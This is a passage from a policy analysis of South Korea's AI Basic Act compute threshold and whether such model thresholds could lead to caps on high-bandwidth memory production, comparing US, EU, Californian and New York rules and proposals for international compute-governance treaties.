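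The two readings are compatible, and together they explain the record better than either does alone. Seoul accepts Washington's right to set the rule, or at least doesn't contest it, and then bargains over how much the rule costs Korean plants. The HBM rule does little to distinguish between the readings because complying with it cost little. The plants in China are a better test because more money was at stake there, and Seoul still negotiated rather than defy the rule.

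None of this is strong evidence that Korea wants limits on chips, because a government firmly opposed to an output limit would almost certainly have complied with the HBM rule too. In the earlier invented example, suppose an open government had a 98% chance of complying and a closed one had a 95% chance. Compliance would then raise the estimated probability that Korea is open only from 10% to about 10.3%.

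The record helps predict how Korea would negotiate if Washington ever proposed an output limit. Seoul would probably ask for an exemption rather than refuse openly, but fully exempting one of the main HBM producers would defeat the limit's purpose. Seoul would then have to bargain over the size of its quota, the starting date and compensation. Korean firms could tolerate restrictions on their Chinese plants because they remained free to expand at home, but a worldwide limit would remove that freedom.

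## Whether other governments with compute thresholds have also limited chips

No government that has adopted a compute threshold for models has capped the number of chips its manufacturers may make. If such thresholds tended to lead to limits on hardware, these governments should show some movement toward hardware limits.

| Jurisdiction | Model threshold | Main duties | Reporting of hardware | Export controls on chips | Limit on chip output |
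|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report incidents, protect the model and its infrastructure | No register of clusters; developers document training compute | Member states license exports, including Dutch lithography machines | None |
| US, 2023 order (revoked) | 10^26, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | Report training plans, security measures and test results | Clusters above 10^20 FLOP/s | Yes, under separate rules that are still in force | None |
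| California | 10^26 | Publish information about the model and report serious incidents; the largest developers also publish a safety framework | None | A federal matter | None |
| New York, from January 2027 | 10^26 | Similar to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours | None | A federal matter | None |
| South Korea | 10^26, with further conditions | Assess and reduce risks, prepare for incidents, report to the ministry | None | Seoul licenses strategic goods; American law restricts HBM sales to China | None |

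The two American states could not have controlled chip exports, so their record is weak evidence on whether compute thresholds lead to limits on chips. California's law also sets up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster. Its legislature therefore combined safety duties for large models with support for more computing, much as Korea's did.

### The American cluster rule

Of these five rules, only the 2023 executive order covered machines as well as models. President Biden based its reporting duties on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute* quotes the order's definition of a cluster. Machines counted as a cluster if they were in one data centre, were connected by networking faster than 100 gigabits a second,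 and had a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second for training AI. Companies had to tell the government about any such cluster they had, including its location and computing power.

Data Center Dynamics reported that the order did not specify the numerical precision of those operations. An Nvidia H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so the threshold was about 50,000 H100s if measured in 8-bit operations and 100,000 if measured in 16-bit.

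The order's two tests complemented each other. A cluster of 100,000 H100s can perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days, so one a quarter of that size would need about four months. The smaller cluster's owner would have to report the model but not the hardware. The cluster test covered companies that had built a very large facility but not yet trained anything on it. As Heim and Koessler point out, it applied to simply having computing infrastructure, which a company can also use to run existing models.

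Ansari considers the order a precedent because it showed that governments can administer compute-based reporting rules. Nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if a company wanted to hide something, and Ansari finds that the United States, the EU and Britain all relied on developers' own figures. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but had not finalised it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

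The Biden administration wanted companies to build more and bigger clusters. On 14 January 2025 it ordered federal agencies to help companies build large AI data centres, and wanted this done "with speed and scale", according to the White House's *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order on Advancing U.S. Leadership* (2025). SecurityWeek reports that the order offered government sites for these data centres and came just after the administration had proposed new restrictions on chip exports. Those restrictions would have capped most countries' imports of AI chips, the closest any government with a model threshold has come to limiting the quantity of hardware. But Nvidia could have sold the same chips to American data centres, and the administration was trying to get more of those built.

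California's legislature also approved a cluster rule in 2024. Senate Bill 1047 set a model threshold of 10^26 operations and put duties on the operators of clusters with a capacity of 10^20 operations a second. Operators would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing to train such a model, and be able to shut down their work. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, mainly because it focused on the largest and most expensive models. The law California passed a year later kept the model threshold and left out the duties on clusters. The change shows how easily legislators can adopt a model threshold without regulating clusters, but it doesn't prove that the cluster rule was unacceptable, because Newsom's objection was not chiefly about hardware.

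### Why Korea's omission of a cluster rule reveals little

Korea's science ministry cited the American threshold for models when it explained its own, but there is no sign that it considered the American threshold for clusters. Accounts of the decree's drafts and reports of the amendments proposed in 2026 don't mention a cluster threshold. One of the roughly 19 bills that the National Assembly merged into the Act may have contained something similar, but the Act does not.

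The ministry probably couldn't have added a rule on computing clusters by decree, because Article 32 lets a decree set only the level of training compute. When the ministry published its draft in November 2025, the American order had been revoked ten months earlier, and California's law had no cluster rule to copy.

The Assembly's choice is slightly more informative, since it passed the Act in December 2024, while the American order was still in force. But a rule at the American level would have applied to almost nothing in Korea. The 10,000 B200 accelerators that the science minister asked for in July 2026 have a combined speed of

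10,000 × 2.25 × 10^15 = 2.25 × 10^19 FLOP/s,

less than a quarter of the American threshold. Korea would need about 44,000 of them in one data centre to reach it. Legislators could therefore have left out the rule because they disliked it, because they saw no use for it or because nobody suggested it. If they had adopted it, that would have been modest evidence of interest in monitoring hardware, but still not of interest in making less of it.

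### What so few cases can show

No government has moved from a model threshold to an output limit. It would be wrong to conclude that this can't happen, because there are so few cases. Apart from Korea, only the EU and the federal United States have had both a threshold and the power to restrict chip exports. Suppose that each such government had an even chance of adopting an output limit within a few years. The chance that neither would have done so yet is

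0.5 × 0.5 = 25%.

So someone who believed that adopting a compute threshold makes a government much more likely to limit chips would have little reason to be surprised. Counting California and New York would lower the figure to about 6%, but they shouldn't be counted as independent cases, since they adopted the same threshold as the federal order and have much less power over the chip industry. The rules are also recent, and the oldest dates from October 2023 and lasted 15 months.

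The order of events is better evidence. The United States began its broad chip controls on China in October 2022 for military and strategic reasons, a year before it set a model threshold, and kept them after the threshold ended. Japan restricts exports of chipmaking equipment but has no compute threshold. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) describes Japan's 2025 AI law as relying on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure instead of penalties for companies. Governments have evidently been able to restrict hardware without first regulating models, and the two kinds of rule have come from different concerns.

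Heim and Koessler mention an early draft of a Chinese AI law that used training compute as one criterion for "critical AI". There is no sign that the draft became law, so China isn't a clear example of a government with a compute threshold.

### What proposals for chip limits ask of memory makers

Researchers and campaigners have proposed going much further than governments have. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, six include tracking chip production, three include inspecting chip plants, and two include production caps. A memory maker would therefore be more likely to have its output tracked than capped, at least in the first version of an agreement.

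Counting HBM stacks provides a check on the number of accelerators. If each accelerator uses eight stacks, as a B200 does, eight million stacks are enough for at most one million accelerators. If the packaging factories report only 900,000 accelerators, the other 800,000 stacks might be defective or in storage, or someone might have used them to build 100,000 accelerators in secret. Inspectors would need records from both the memory makers and the packagers to find out.

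The two proposals with production caps treat Korea differently. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes an international agreement under which governments, including South Korea's, would divide production quotas among their own manufacturers. Companies would need a licence to produce above a set level and could lose it for exceeding their quota. The proposal gives no figure for the cap. It is modelled partly on OPEC, the oil producers' group, and on the American farm law of 1933, under which the government paid farmers to grow less.

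The quotas would apply to finished accelerators, so they would affect Samsung and SK Hynix mostly through smaller orders. The proposal also suggests tracking the equipment used to make HBM. Chip plants would register the volume and destination of their output and log every batch of wafers. Inspectors could compare these records with shipments, sometimes without warning. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a working group including the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could define which chips to register. This would let Korea help write the rules from the start, but China is not among the four named members.

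Scher and colleagues' draft treaty is mainly a ban on large training runs, but its sixth article covers chip production and lists HBM fabrication as a stage to monitor. A plant that inspectors couldn't track would have to stop making AI chips until they could track it. China would have a central role, because a council initially made up of the United States and China could then limit total annual production, leaving enough to replace ageing chips and allow a modest expansion.

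That limit could still leave a large market. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. If each chip lasted four years, about five million would need replacing each year. Memory makers would keep the orders for memory in those replacements but lose most of the growth they are building new plants to supply.

Other clauses might worry Korean companies more than the cap. The draft restricts research into better ways of making AI chips or their components, which would probably cover new generations of HBM. The whole council would also have to approve any transfer of AI chipmaking equipment, even between members. If equipment for HBM counted, China could veto SK Hynix's purchase of a machine from the Netherlands. Korea could ask for a seat, since the council may admit states with particular leverage over AI development, and few have more than Korea, which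 makes most of the world's HBM.

Some proposals cover only verification. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes records that track components through the supply chain, inventory audits and continuous monitoring of chip plants, none of which requires a company to produce less. But *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) shows how the same inspections could help enforce a cap, because inspectors who check what a plant makes can also check that it stays below a maximum number of chips. Governments could verify a complete shutdown through satellite images and electricity use. Accepting inspection would therefore make a later limit easier to enforce, which gives memory makers a reason to resist inspection even if nobody has yet proposed a quota.

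### From Article 32 to an output limit

Apart from memory, foreign companies do much of the work on an AI system's hardware, from Nvidia's designs to final assembly by contractors such as Hon Hai and Wistron (*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, 2026). Korea could therefore take only the early steps towards an output limit by itself.

| Step | What Korea has now | Whose participation it needs |
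|---|---|---|
| Check the training compute that developers report | A power to investigate suspected breaches, suspended during the grace period | Korea, with records from mostly American developers |
| Register large computing clusters | A plan to survey the country's GPUs, for allocation | Korea alone, under a new law |
| Count all HBM produced | Samsung's and SK Hynix's own records | Korea; the United States for Micron; China for its own makers |
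| Match HBM to finished accelerators | No system | Taiwan for TSMC's packaging; the United States for Nvidia's orders; China for its accelerators |
| Let foreign inspectors into memory plants | No agreement | Korea and the other members, including the United States and China |
| Set a worldwide ceiling and divide it | No agreement | The United States, China, Taiwan and Korea at least |
| Enforce a quota on Korean companies | No basis in the AI Basic Act | Korea, with protection from foreign competition law |

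Taiwan's participation is awkward because many governments don't recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest following nuclear practice. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear facilities under an arrangement that includes the United States. A similar arrangement could cover TSMC, though China would have to tolerate it.

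The first two steps aren't necessary for the rest. A government could agree to count HBM without having investigated a developer under a model threshold. There are good arguments on both sides about whether Article 32 makes the later steps easier.

### Why a model threshold might lead to hardware limits

A government that wants to enforce a limit on total computation (FLOP) eventually has to consider computing speed (FLOP/s), because the total depends on how fast the machines are and how long they run. Scher and colleagues use this relationship to set their limit on unmonitored hardware. Sixteen H100s, running in 8-bit arithmetic at half their rated speed, take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24, where the draft treaty's ban begins. They would need 200 years to reach Korea's threshold. To reach it within a year, a developer would need about 3,200 H100s running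 at the same speed.

The Korean ministry could use this calculation to decide which data centres to watch. A register of clusters with more than about 3,000 H100s, or the equivalent, would let it catch most attempts to secretly train a model above the threshold in Korea. This would take much less work than monitoring every cluster of 16, and officials who had learned to audit training records under Article 32 would know what to ask for.

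Better training methods could increase the pressure to do this. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 3.7 × 10^24 in three years. To keep covering equally capable models, a government would have to lower its threshold and monitor smaller clusters.

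The law also sets a precedent, because Korea has accepted that the state may put duties on a developer based on the amount of computation involved, before anyone has shown that a particular model caused harm. Arms control gives some reason to expect further steps. Treaties often start by requiring governments to declare what they have, and limits can follow. The United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of their strategic missile launchers in 1972 and agreed to large reductions in 1991. For this reason, Scher and colleagues propose building up to their treaty in stages.

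### Why it might not

The relationship between FLOP and FLOP/s links model thresholds to data centres, but only indirectly to the memory plants that supply them. Makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) measure their output in stacks and gigabytes, and a stack's value depends on how quickly it moves data. Someone who can audit a training run still has to learn how to audit wafer batches, and a model threshold doesn't determine how many stacks the world should produce.

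A compute threshold also has a different purpose from a ceiling. Heim and Koessler want it only as a first filter, and would let a government raise it if large models proved less risky than feared, or if cheaper computing brought too many small developers under the rule. On this view, a successful threshold lets companies keep training larger models because someone is checking them. A government could even argue against chip limits by saying that Article 32 already manages the danger at the level of the model.

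Better training methods could have the opposite effect from the one described above. If the same capability takes less computation each year, officials may stop counting computation and judge models by what they can do. The Korean bill to designate dangerous models already moves toward that approach.

The arms control comparison is also weaker for Korea than for the United States and China. Missile treaties limited weapons that governments owned and paid for, whereas private companies sell HBM at a large profit. A closer precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited the production of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Governments had strong scientific evidence of harm, and chemical companies could develop and sell substitutes. Samsung and SK Hynix could return to making ordinary memory, but they would have no substitute to sell to their AI customers.

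It is therefore plausible that a country with a compute threshold for models would also accept a register of large clusters. The United States briefly had both, and Korea could introduce a register for its own purposes. The case for a limit on memory production is much weaker. That step would need new law, different officials and a bargain among several governments, and companies that had little to fear from Article 32 would have strong reasons to oppose it.
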